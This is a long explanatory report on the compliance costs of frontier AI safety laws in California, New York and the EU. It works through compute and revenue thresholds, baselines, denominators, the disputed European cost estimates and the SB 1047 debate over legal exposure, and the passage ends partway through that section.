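# What frontier AI safety regulation costs developers

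## What the rules require and how their cost is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, whose training took more computing power than a threshold set in law. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. Engineers measure its scale in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the one in California and New York.

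The law now requires developers of frontier AI models to write down how they assess and limit severe risks, publish reports, tell the authorities about incidents and, in some places, open their records to auditors. People disagree about how much this costs, in good part because they compare the cost with different measures of a developer's spending. A cost of $1 million is 1% of one sensible measure and 0.02% of another.

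### Who pays

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, which spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their systems. A law needs a rule to identify these firms, and that rule determines who bears the cost.

Rules usually set their thresholds by training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) summarises the case for doing so, which is that compute correlates with capability and risk, developers can count it early, and outsiders can check the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several objections. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller companies over time. It also misses some strong models, such as o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics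 but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. It is also unclear what to count. A training run that crashes and restarts uses some compute twice, and a developer may use a great deal of compute to generate one model's training data with another. Two states could reasonably disagree about whether any of this counts, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower total. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if regulators then start auditing the count, developers will bear a substantial burden with no matching gain in safety.

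Legislators have added money tests, mostly to exempt small companies. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, covered a new model only if its training compute also cost at least $100 million. The California and New York laws define a "large frontier developer" as a company with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model test. Their sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development (R&D) for general-purpose AI, though the figure is only an illustration.

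These tests can produce different results for the same company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $386 million in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, which draws on the company's prospectus for a stock market listing. A $500 million revenue test for that year would have excluded one of the leading developers. A $1 billion R&D test would very probably have covered it, because Anthropic also made an operating loss of $2.98 billion, which puts its operating costs at almost $3.4 billion. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue reached nearly $4.6 billion, so the two tests would have produced the same result. They would differ again for any new laboratory that spends heavily before it earns much revenue.

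To count as a large frontier developer, a company has to meet both the compute test and the revenue test. Casper and colleagues instead recommend separate triggers for compute and development cost, either of which would be enough, because a developer can trade one against the other. For example, it can pay people to write training data, which is expensive but uses no compute, or generate the data with a model, which costs less but uses a lot of compute. Requiring both tests spares more small companies but makes it easier for a large one to escape the definition by staying below one of the thresholds. Revenue is harder to adjust in this way than development cost, which is one point in favour of the states' choice.

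### Five kinds of duty

Belfield (2024) sorted the demands on developers into four groups: advance notice of training runs, information about security, reports on large data centres, and the results of safety tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested at the time of his veto, concentrated instead on public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. For counting costs, it is most useful to sort the duties by who does the work, which gives five kinds.

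**Documents.** A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A transparency report accompanies a new model and covers its uses, limits and risk assessments. The EU's fuller version, the model report, goes to the regulator. Policy staff and lawyers write these documents, and safety researchers supply the substance. The framework is close to a fixed cost, since a company with ten times the revenue does not need a framework ten times as long, and after the first year the work is mainly revision. Reports, however, recur with each model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a company does a frontier training run only once or twice a year, but releases now come faster. In September 2026 alone, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. How much of the cost recurs therefore depends on whether a law treats an updated model as a new one.

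Before a company can report an incident, its engineers and security staff have to notice that something has gone wrong, such as a theft of model weights or a model acting outside its permissions. Lawyers then decide whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident and submit the report before the deadline. Filling in the form takes hours, but the company has to pay for monitoring continuously, and that cost grows with the number of users and the number of tasks its own staff hand over to models.

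**Security.** Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Security engineers protect them with access controls, hardened data centres and checks on staff. This cost grows with the company, because these protections must cover every new employee with access and every new site that holds a copy. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170% more than a year earlier (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*), so a security budget that covered the smaller company would no longer be enough.

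**Testing and audits.** Before a release, researchers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold up. The developer pays for their salaries and computing time, and they repeat much of the work for each model. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether the developer meets a standard or follows its own safety framework. The developer pays fees for every audit, whether or not it has a new model, and its employees spend time answering the auditor's questions.

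**Legal work.** In-house counsel and outside law firms work out what the duties mean, advise on borderline cases and set up channels for employees to report dangers without fear of retaliation. A whistleblower channel is mostly a fixed cost, plus some training for each new employee. Other legal costs depend less on company size than on the number of jurisdictions and how much their rules differ. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation between states critical to reducing the burden on developers. This category also includes legal exposure, which is the expected cost of penalties, lawsuits and defence, plus the cost of not knowing what a vague duty requires. Companies are not billed for that uncertainty, and it is the hardest item on the list to estimate.

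### Compliance cost, baseline and incremental cost

Compliance cost is everything a developer spends or forgoes to meet a legal duty, including revenue lost to delay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If one more week of testing before a release cost the company 1% of a week's revenue, it would lose about $13 million. An estimate that covers only staff hours and fees leaves out this loss, as would one based only on burden hours, the staff hours that a public body expects a reporting duty to take.

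Much of this money would be spent anyway. The baseline is what the developer would have done and spent without the law, and the incremental cost is what remains of the compliance cost after subtracting it. Written as a share:

share = (cost with the law − cost without it) / spending

If a developer spends $10 million on testing a model under a new law and would have spent $9 million on the same tests without it, the law's incremental cost is $1 million. If the model's training run cost $100 million, the law adds 1% to that cost. Dividing the whole testing budget by the cost of the run gives 10%, which overstates the law's cost by a factor of ten.

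The baseline differs from duty to duty. A company that already publishes a safety framework pays only for the changes the law requires, whereas a company that has never hired an outside auditor pays for the whole audit. Even if a company's practice stays the same, the added cost is a little above zero, because a voluntary document that becomes a legal obligation needs a lawyer's review and carries some legal risk. Subtracting the cost of voluntary work also assumes that developers would have continued that work without the law, which is open to question.

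Arguments about cost often don't separate what a rule adds from what developers would spend anyway. Belfield wrote that compliance costs "would be a small fraction of the overall cost of development", reasoning that a company's capacity to undergo scrutiny is likely to correlate with its resources. He gave no figures, and his reasoning shows only that large developers can afford to comply, not that the cost would be small. His point about risk assessment is stronger because it addresses the added cost. Developers already assess risks when they plan a training run, he argues, so meeting best practice and sharing the result with a government would add little.

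### Three denominators

When compliance cost is expressed as a percentage, the choice of denominator causes at least as much trouble as the cost estimate. Writers divide by the cost of the final training run, by a year's R&D spending, or by revenue. An incremental cost of $1 million is 1% of a $100 million training run, 0.2% of $500 million in revenue, and 0.02% of a $5 billion annual R&D budget, so equally correct percentages can differ by a factor of fifty.

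**The final training run** is the run that produces the model a company releases. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which costs about $70 million at a dollar an hour and twice that at two dollars. An estimate from mid-2024 put the cost of a run this size at roughly $70 million. People still cite that figure in arguments about thresholds, but it is more than two years old, reflects the chips and prices of its time, and describes a model that only just reaches the US threshold. It does not give the cost of a leading model in late 2026, which developers generally do not publish.

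This denominator makes compliance look expensive because it omits most of what it takes to build a model, including failed runs, smaller experiments, generated data and salaries. The developers of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. Compliance costs of $1 million would be about 17% of that figure. Casper and colleagues object that it excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which V3 learned, so the true cost was much greater. Their own broader count covers technical costs but leaves out labour, operations and hardware purchases. They would also let developers exclude work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as tests for national security dangers. This exclusion makes sense where a law has a cost threshold, because otherwise extra safety testing could push a developer over it. But it also means that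 safety spending may be missing from the denominator when compliance is calculated as a share of development cost.

**Yearly R&D** includes spending on experiments and failures. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* starts with the $8.95 billion that the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. This is a rough stand-in for R&D because it leaves out researchers' salaries and includes the compute that Anthropic's own staff use in their daily work. Spending has risen steeply since. Financial Express reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months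 of 2026 were up by $14.4 billion, or 329%, on the same period of 2025, which implies a total of nearly $19 billion for all purposes. A budget of this size supports many models and much research that leads to none, so a duty that is expensive relative to a single model's budget can be a very small share of yearly R&D.

**Revenue** has the advantage that companies report it and auditors check it, but it doesn't measure what a company spends on AI. Google could compare the cost of a safety framework with its advertising income, which would make the cost look small. The same cost would look larger at a company with little revenue. Anthropic had revenue of only $41 million in 2023 and an operating loss of $551 million, so a $1 million cost would have been 2.4% of its revenue but less than 0.2% of its operating costs. Revenue also doesn't show whether a company has money left over. *Anthropic,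 Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) cites revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion for OpenAI in 2025, figures from a leaked audited statement that the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 even as its quarterly revenue rose to about $17 billion.

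Booked revenue, the amount a company records over a past period, is also easy to confuse with run-rate revenue, which scales a recent short period up to a year. The two differ widely for a fast-growing company. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a page by an investment firm and so a weaker source than the prospectus, puts Anthropic's run-rate at $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. Booked revenue for those years was $386 million and $4.585 billion, so for 2024 only the run-rate is above the $500 million threshold. Run-rate revenue also depends on which period is scaled up. Anthropic booked $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), which works out to about $19 billion and $46 billion a year. Booked revenue is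 the safer denominator, and the table uses it throughout.

| Denominator | Amount | Period or date | $1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP | about $70 million | mid-2024 estimate | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | first half of 2026 | at most 0.017% |
| OpenAI's booked revenue | $13.07 billion | 2025 | 0.008% |
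| Anthropic's booked revenue | $4.585 billion | 2025 | 0.022% |
| Anthropic's booked revenue | $33.24 billion | first nine months of 2026 | 0.003% |

A compliance cost expressed as a share of revenue or training cost has to cover the same year or the same model as the figure it is divided by. Frameworks and audits are annual company costs, while a transparency report is a cost of one model. Dividing a year's compliance costs by the cost of one training run overstates the share for a developer that trains several models, and dividing the cost of one report by a year's revenue understates it.

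Comparing a rule's cost with the cost of a training run is the right way to judge whether the rule could deter a company from training one more model. Comparing it with R&D spending shows how much research the money could have funded instead, and comparing it with revenue gives a first idea of whether the company can afford it. Because of the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers, a requirement that costs $1 million can't exceed 0.2% of their revenue, and the share shrinks further as companies and their models grow.

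## The first European cost estimates, 2021 to 2023

Critics of the EU's AI Act often cite much larger shares than these. Two claims have circulated since 2021: that the Act adds up to 17% to the cost of developing an AI system, and that it costs a small company about €400,000 per system. Both trace back to one study, which estimated costs for ordinary business software, not frontier models. The first detailed estimate for models like GPT-4 came in December 2023 and put the cost at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model, but those shares depend heavily on what counts as investment.

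### The 17% figure

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by its use and applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students or decides who gets a place at a school. For these systems, companies would have to check their training data, keep records, inform users, arrange human oversight and make sure the system was accurate and robust. The Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate the cost. Their estimates appear in Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

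The researchers used the Standard Cost Model, a common government method for estimating the cost of paperwork. They listed the tasks that each requirement creates, took the minutes for each task from a German government table, and multiplied by a wage of €32 an hour. One system needed about 343 hours of work, or €10,977. They added €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time over a year, for a total of €29,277. They assumed that an average custom-made system costs €170,000 to develop, based on price guides from the websites of marketing and software companies. The €29,277 total is 17.2% of that development cost.

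The 17% estimate is for a company that does none of the required work before the law arrives. Renda and colleagues then estimated how much of this work companies do anyway, reasoning that sectors which handle a lot of data are better prepared. They assumed that existing practice could cover at most half of the cost, gave the IT sector that full 50%, and let other sectors catch up over time. On these assumptions, the average cost falls to €18,629 by 2025, or 11% of development cost. For an IT company it would be 8.6%. Because the 50% cap is an assumption, the 11% estimate is not much more reliable than the 17%.

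The European Commission used the same cost table for its own impact assessment but counted less of it:

| Requirement | Cost per system | How the Commission treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, as a running cost for the system's users |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, because companies need a working product anyway |

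The three remaining items come to a little over €10,000. The Commission then deducted about a third for work that companies would do anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It called this "roughly 4-5%" of €170,000, although the actual share is 3.5% to 4.1%. People who cite "the Commission's figure" may therefore mean 17%, 11% or 4–5%. Haataja and Bryson (2021) warn in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the study and the impact assessment should be treated separately for this reason.

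The cost can exceed 17%. Some systems would also need a certificate from an outside body, which Renda and colleagues estimated at €16,800 to €23,000, or another 10–14% of development cost. They left out external legal advice and did not estimate the cost of the delay while a company waits for its certificate. Several of the experts they consulted thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff.

None of these calculations covers a frontier model. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users, and that work further up the supply chain would be regulated once it reached the market inside such a product. A company that sells other businesses access to a large model is further up the chain. The method is also unsuitable for a model that large, because it treats a more expensive system as several average ones. Applying the 17% to a model that cost €170 million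 means counting it as 1,000 systems. Its developer would need 1,000 separate rounds of security testing and 200 extra full-time employees, at a total cost of €29 million. Nobody has argued that the Act requires anything like this.

### The €400,000 figure

The second well-known estimate came from Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry US think tank. His report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he added that a typical small or mid-sized company deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

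Most of that money pays for a quality management system, a company's set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The draft Act required one from every provider of a high-risk system. Renda and colleagues based their estimate on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips. He estimated that a company with 100 employees bringing one medical device to market would spend €193,000 to €330,050 to set up a quality management system from nothing. Maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly for the salary of one person to run it. At a workshop, six of eleven respondents judged his numbers the most realistic.

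CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggests that Mueller simply added €330,000 and €71,400 together. He probably did, but Renda and colleagues had published the same sum as the top of their first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450, so the problem is how Mueller described it.

Only €13,000 to €37,500 of the €400,000 is specific to one product, for writing its documentation and having an outside body review it. The rest is for setting up, auditing and running company-wide procedures, so a second product would add far less. The figure is also for a company with no quality management system. One that has to upgrade an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 at the outset, much of it for audits. The company in the example has 100 employees, but Mueller applied the figure to companies with up to 50. For a company of 50, Renda and colleagues calculated €216,000 to €319,000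 in the first year. Halving the workforce reduces the upper figure by only about a fifth because much of the cost doesn't depend on company size.

Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the quality management cost would reduce the profits of an average small or mid-sized company by 40%. He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin, which gives a profit of €1 million. The 40% reduction applies at most to the first year of a company that has to build its quality management system from scratch. In later years, the upkeep of €71,400 would reduce profits by about 7%.

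### The dispute over what companies already do

Mueller's €31 billion can be reconstructed from Renda and colleagues' projections of yearly costs for the whole EU market under several scenarios. The highest scenario assumes that the rules cover every AI system, that no company already does any of the required work, and that the AI market grows fast. Costs for 2021 to 2025 then total €31.3 billion. If the rules cover a tenth of systems and the cost of work companies already do is subtracted, the total for the same years and market growth is €2.4 billion. Almost all of the difference comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk.

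Neither the Commission nor Mueller had measured the share of AI systems that would be high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%, and Mueller called the 10% used in the study arbitrary. He told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that the sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy, and that regulators could extend the list later. A Commission official replied that the draft covered only particular uses within those sectors, which is the better reading of the draft. Even if 35% of systems were high-risk, the cost would be about €11 billion, roughly a third of Mueller's total.

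They also disagreed about the baseline. The Commission official said that companies have to make their products accurate and robust anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller answered that, if so, there was less need for the law. The official responded that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on the good will of companies. Both positions are partly right. When most companies already do what a law requires, the law on average costs little and changes little. Its cost falls mainly on the companies that had not been doing the work, whose behaviour the law is meant to change.

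The argument over quality management systems was sharper. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Commission staff said their impact assessment left out this cost because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system, and that including it would be "misleading". The official who spoke to Tech Monitor called a company that had to set one up from scratch a "truly exceptional case". Mueller replied that if established companies already had these systems, the requirement would protect them from new competitors. He also said the Commission should offer to reimburse companies for these costs if it believed there would be none.

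In the impact assessment, the Commission reasoned that companies whose products already go through an outside safety assessment have a quality management system. It presumed that companies selling remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, have one too, because no customer would risk buying from them otherwise. But the draft also required one from companies in neither group, such as a start-up that sells software for grading exams. Renda and colleagues found that many software companies were having to certify such a system for the first time under the EU's medical device rules. So some companies would have paid the full amount, and leaving it out altogether understated the cost for new entrants. Mueller was wrong, though, to present the most expensive case as typical.

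Cost figures based on the draft were still being cited in March 2026, when The Parliament Magazine published an industry opinion piece titled *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. It gave initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 employees that makes a high-risk AI tool. That estimate, too, is for industrial products containing AI, so it has no bearing on what a frontier developer pays for a safety framework or a model report.

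### The Future Society's estimate for large models

By 2023 lawmakers were also debating rules for the models underneath such products. In June the European Parliament adopted a draft with an Article 28b on "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models. The article would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system. The duties finally adopted are different. In December 2023, shortly before the last round of negotiations, the policy organisation The Future Society calculated the cost of complying with Article 28b in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It chose Article 28b because this was the most demanding proposal under discussion.

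The estimate has three parts. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they add up as follows.

**Internal evaluation costs €362,500.** The developer adds five full-time staff for three months. Three are operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year each, and two are researchers who try to make the model misbehave, on €424,906 a year each, the highest salary The Future Society could find for such a job at Anthropic. The Future Society assumes that each tenfold increase in a model's compute adds a third to the testing time.

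**The Future Society estimates that external evaluation costs a developer €101,162.** Outside experts work for ten days at $3,000 a day, the developer assigns the equivalent of one and a half employees to help them for a month, and the evaluator charges €30,000 in flat fees. This comes to about €92,000, and the rest covers a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation. The Future Society puts that chance at 75% for GPT-4 and 90% for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. It also assumes that each evaluation of the 10^26 FLOP model lasts three months, which raises the cost to €410,201.

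**Documentation and quality management cost €360,000**, whatever the size of the model. This figure combines two of the 2021 estimates, €330,000 for a quality management system and up to €30,000 for technical documentation. The Future Society thus counted in full the cost that Commission staff had wanted to leave out.

That last part is the weakest. Cobbaert's €330,000 already includes up to €30,000 for product documentation, so The Future Society counted the documentation twice. It also left out the annual upkeep of €71,400. More importantly, the figure is for a medical device company with 100 employees and assumes a wage of €32 an hour for most of the labour, while the rest of the memo uses San Francisco salaries. A quality management system for a frontier developer with thousands of employees would probably cost several times as much. But a developer sets up such a system once, and The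 Future Society charges the whole amount to every model. Without better data, there is no way to tell whether this overstatement is larger than the understatement from using a small company's costs.

The compliance cost for a 10^24 FLOP model totals €823,662. The Future Society estimates the investment in such a model at €60.7 million and gives the compliance cost as 1.34% of it. Dividing the two figures gives 1.36%; the published percentage is correct only if the compliance cost is added to the investment. The compliance cost is €1.03 million (0.22%) for GPT-4 and €1.41 million (0.07%) for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which no company had yet built.

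### What counts as investment

The percentages are so low partly because the investment includes buying the chips. For GPT-4, The Future Society assumed 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million. It added €124 million for networking and other hardware, €41 million for a year of staff costs and about €2 million for energy, for a total of €457 million. It counted the full amount as the cost of one model and ignored what the hardware would be worth afterwards.

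The Future Society argues for counting the purchase price of the chips because a company has to raise that money before it can train anything, and because cloud providers often had no cluster large enough to rent. This fairly describes what it took to enter the market in 2023. But a developer can use the same chips to train its next model and to serve customers, so the purchase price overstates the cost of any one model.

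GPT-4's final training run cost about $41 million, by one estimate. A compliance cost of about €1 million is roughly 2.5% of that amount, or 2.7% after converting the euros to dollars. This share is more than ten times The Future Society's figure.

The memo's own numbers give a similar result. If a training run takes three months and the hardware lasts three years, the run uses up a twelfth of the hardware's value. GPT-4's run then costs about €36 million including energy, and compliance is 2.8% of that. Adding back a year of staff costs raises the total to about €78 million and lowers the share to 1.3%. This is probably the most sensible of the three figures for a single model, because it includes the cost of the people who built the model but excludes the hardware value that later models will use.

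The table applies the same assumption about hardware to the other sizes of model. The last column covers hardware and energy only.

| Training compute | Compliance cost | The Future Society's investment figure | Share of that investment | Share of the training run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% | 49% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% | 5.8% |
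| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | €1.03 million | €457 million | 0.22% | 2.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% | 0.8% |

### Why smaller models bear more of the cost

Between the first row and the last, training compute rises a hundredfold and investment about 33-fold, but the compliance cost less than doubles. A quality management system costs the same for any model in the table, and testing takes only somewhat longer for a large one. Compliance costs are therefore a larger share of the investment in a smaller model.

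The 49% in the first row is an extreme case because it leaves out salaries, but the 1.34% is too low for many developers. The Future Society assumed staff costs of €41 million for every model, based on OpenAI's spending in 2022. At 10^24 FLOP, staff costs make up two thirds of the investment. A small laboratory with a tenth of that payroll would invest about €23 million, and compliance would equal 3.5% of that.

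The Commission had described the same effect for small companies in 2021. A large company can spread the cost of learning the rules over more products and the cost of testing over more customers. According to the impact assessment, an average small or mid-sized company produced €174,000 of value a year, so a cost of €6,000 to €7,000 would equal up to 4% of that. For an average large company, which produced €71.6 million, the same cost would equal about 0.01%. This difference is the practical reason for exempting small developers through compute and revenue thresholds, although regulators then give up oversight of their models.

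How quickly the share falls depends on the assumption that testing grows slowly with scale. The Future Society says this is consistent with observed practice, but it had very few models to go by. If GPT-4 had needed 50 extra internal evaluators instead of five, the total would have been €5.6 million. That is 1.2% of The Future Society's investment figure but about 15% of the cost of the training run.

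### Costs the memo leaves out

In its memo, The Future Society recommended tougher binding requirements than those then under negotiation, for models of 10^24 FLOP or more, and said "with great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation. The memo's arithmetic can be checked. Several assumptions, such as the salaries and the extra staff, make compliance look more expensive than it might be, while the choice of investment figure and the list of costs make it look less expensive.

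The memo's estimate omits the cost of delay. In its timetable, internal evaluation at 10^26 FLOP takes more than five months and each external evaluation takes up to three. This may not delay the release if the developer can test while still training and refining the model. If the tests have to wait for the finished model, the release could slip by eight months, or longer if the model fails the first evaluation. The lost revenue could then easily exceed the memo's €1.41 million estimate.

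The estimate also omits the cost of complying with the copyright provision. Article 28b would have required developers of generative models to publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Developers would have had to find out what was in a very large dataset and have lawyers decide how much to disclose.

Some of the article's other requirements could have cost far more than the paperwork. Developers would have had to achieve "appropriate levels" of interpretability (people can understand how a model reaches its outputs), corrigibility (people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity. The Future Society estimated the cost of evaluating these properties and treated much of the rest as existing practice. That was reasonable for filtering harmful speech, which developers already did, but much less so for interpretability, because in 2023 nobody could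 explain in any detail how a model like GPT-4 worked. If a regulator had read the requirement strictly, a developer would have faced an open-ended research programme or a dispute over what "appropriate" meant. The memo includes no costs for lawyers, penalties or lawsuits arising from such a dispute.

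## California's SB 1047 and the cost of legal exposure

In California in 2024, people argued most about the costs of lawyers, penalties and lawsuits, which The Future Society had left out. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California later passed SB 53 instead, and New York passed the RAISE Act. No developer had to comply with SB 1047, so nobody knows what it would have cost. But the debate over legal exposure was unusually detailed, and several drafts of the bill show how a few words can change that exposure.

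### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these, using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million.

The developer had to do much of the work before training. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests, safeguards and conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and put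 senior staff in charge of compliance.

Before releasing a model, or using it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond those three purposes.

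Once the model was in use, a senior executive would have to sign a statement of compliance every year, with the first due within 30 days. The developer would have to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. From 2026, it would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, a requirement Illinois later included in its SB 315.

### What changed between June and August

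Legislators rewrote the bill several times. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) published an analysis that included the bill's text with the committee's proposed amendments. That version differs from the final one in several ways that affect cost.

| Provision | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
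| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour; 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it; 30% for later violations |
| Yearly statement | Under penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
| Outside audit | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release | From 2026, a yearly audit |
| Protocol | Copy to a new state office | Redacted copy to the public and the Attorney General |

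The most important change replaced "reasonable assurance," which concerns the result, with "reasonable care," which concerns what the developer did. A company that tested thoroughly and still produced a dangerous model might have failed the June standard but met the final one. Reasonable care is also close to a rule that California courts already apply. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) cited existing law that holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

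The final text listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison gives a company a concrete benchmark, though one that rises whenever a competitor improves. The bill also kept its ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and because the ban's wording didn't mention care, a careful developer could still have broken it.

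The new base for penalties reduced the possible fine. For a developer that spent $100 million on computing power to train a model and another $300 million on failed runs, experiments and data, the maximum for a first violation would have been $40 million under the June text and $10 million under the final one. The narrower base was also easier to calculate because the final text valued the computing power at average market prices, although disputes over what to count would have remained.

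### The committee's case that the bill was "not onerous"

The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" for three reasons. The requirements applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. The risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers already claimed to follow. And developers needed to be able to shut down a model only if they controlled it.

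The $100 million threshold bears on whether companies could afford to comply, not on how much compliance would cost. The point about existing procedures concerns how much of the required work developers were already doing, and Wiener had made it from the start. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* described the duties as basic precautions in line with leading industry practice, and noted that several large developers had already made voluntary commitments. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, said that most companies were already testing their models to comply with President Biden's 2023 executive order, and that the bill would keep that duty in place if a later president withdrew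 the order.

If Hendrycks was right, the added cost of testing was close to zero while the order was in force. That cost would rise if the order ended and a company wanted to stop testing. The committee's wording also does not account for a developer that only claimed to follow these procedures and would have had to pay for them in full.

More importantly, the argument accounts for the safety work but not the legal exposure. If a company's voluntary safety test turns out to be inadequate, the company may lose some of its reputation. Under SB 1047, the same test could have been evidence in a lawsuit.

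The committee's third reason was mostly right, but the June text was unclear. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, objected that the shutdown duty covered models outside a developer's control. The definition omitted the word "controlled" for the original model, but it required a developer to be able to shut down only those copies it controlled. The final text added the same limit for the original model.

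### Vague duties, misuse and perjury

The best-known objections came from Andreessen Horowitz, in a letter to Wiener, and from a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce. Neither estimated what the paperwork would cost. In a letter that the Assembly committee quoted, the coalition complained of "significant regulatory uncertainty and therefore high compliance costs", suggesting that most of the cost came from not knowing what the law required.

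Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that SB 1047's only guidance on "reasonable assurance" was that it didn't mean full or practical certainty. The firm added that the lack of standard measures of AI safety would make audits difficult for both companies and auditors. A vague duty costs developers money even if nobody sues. They pay for legal opinions, run extra tests in case a court later expects them, and may hold back products. Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple and Meta, which had decided to withhold some AI products from the EU. Apple's decision concerned the EU's rules for large technology platforms, not the AI Act, but it shows that companies sometimes respond to regulation by giving up sales.

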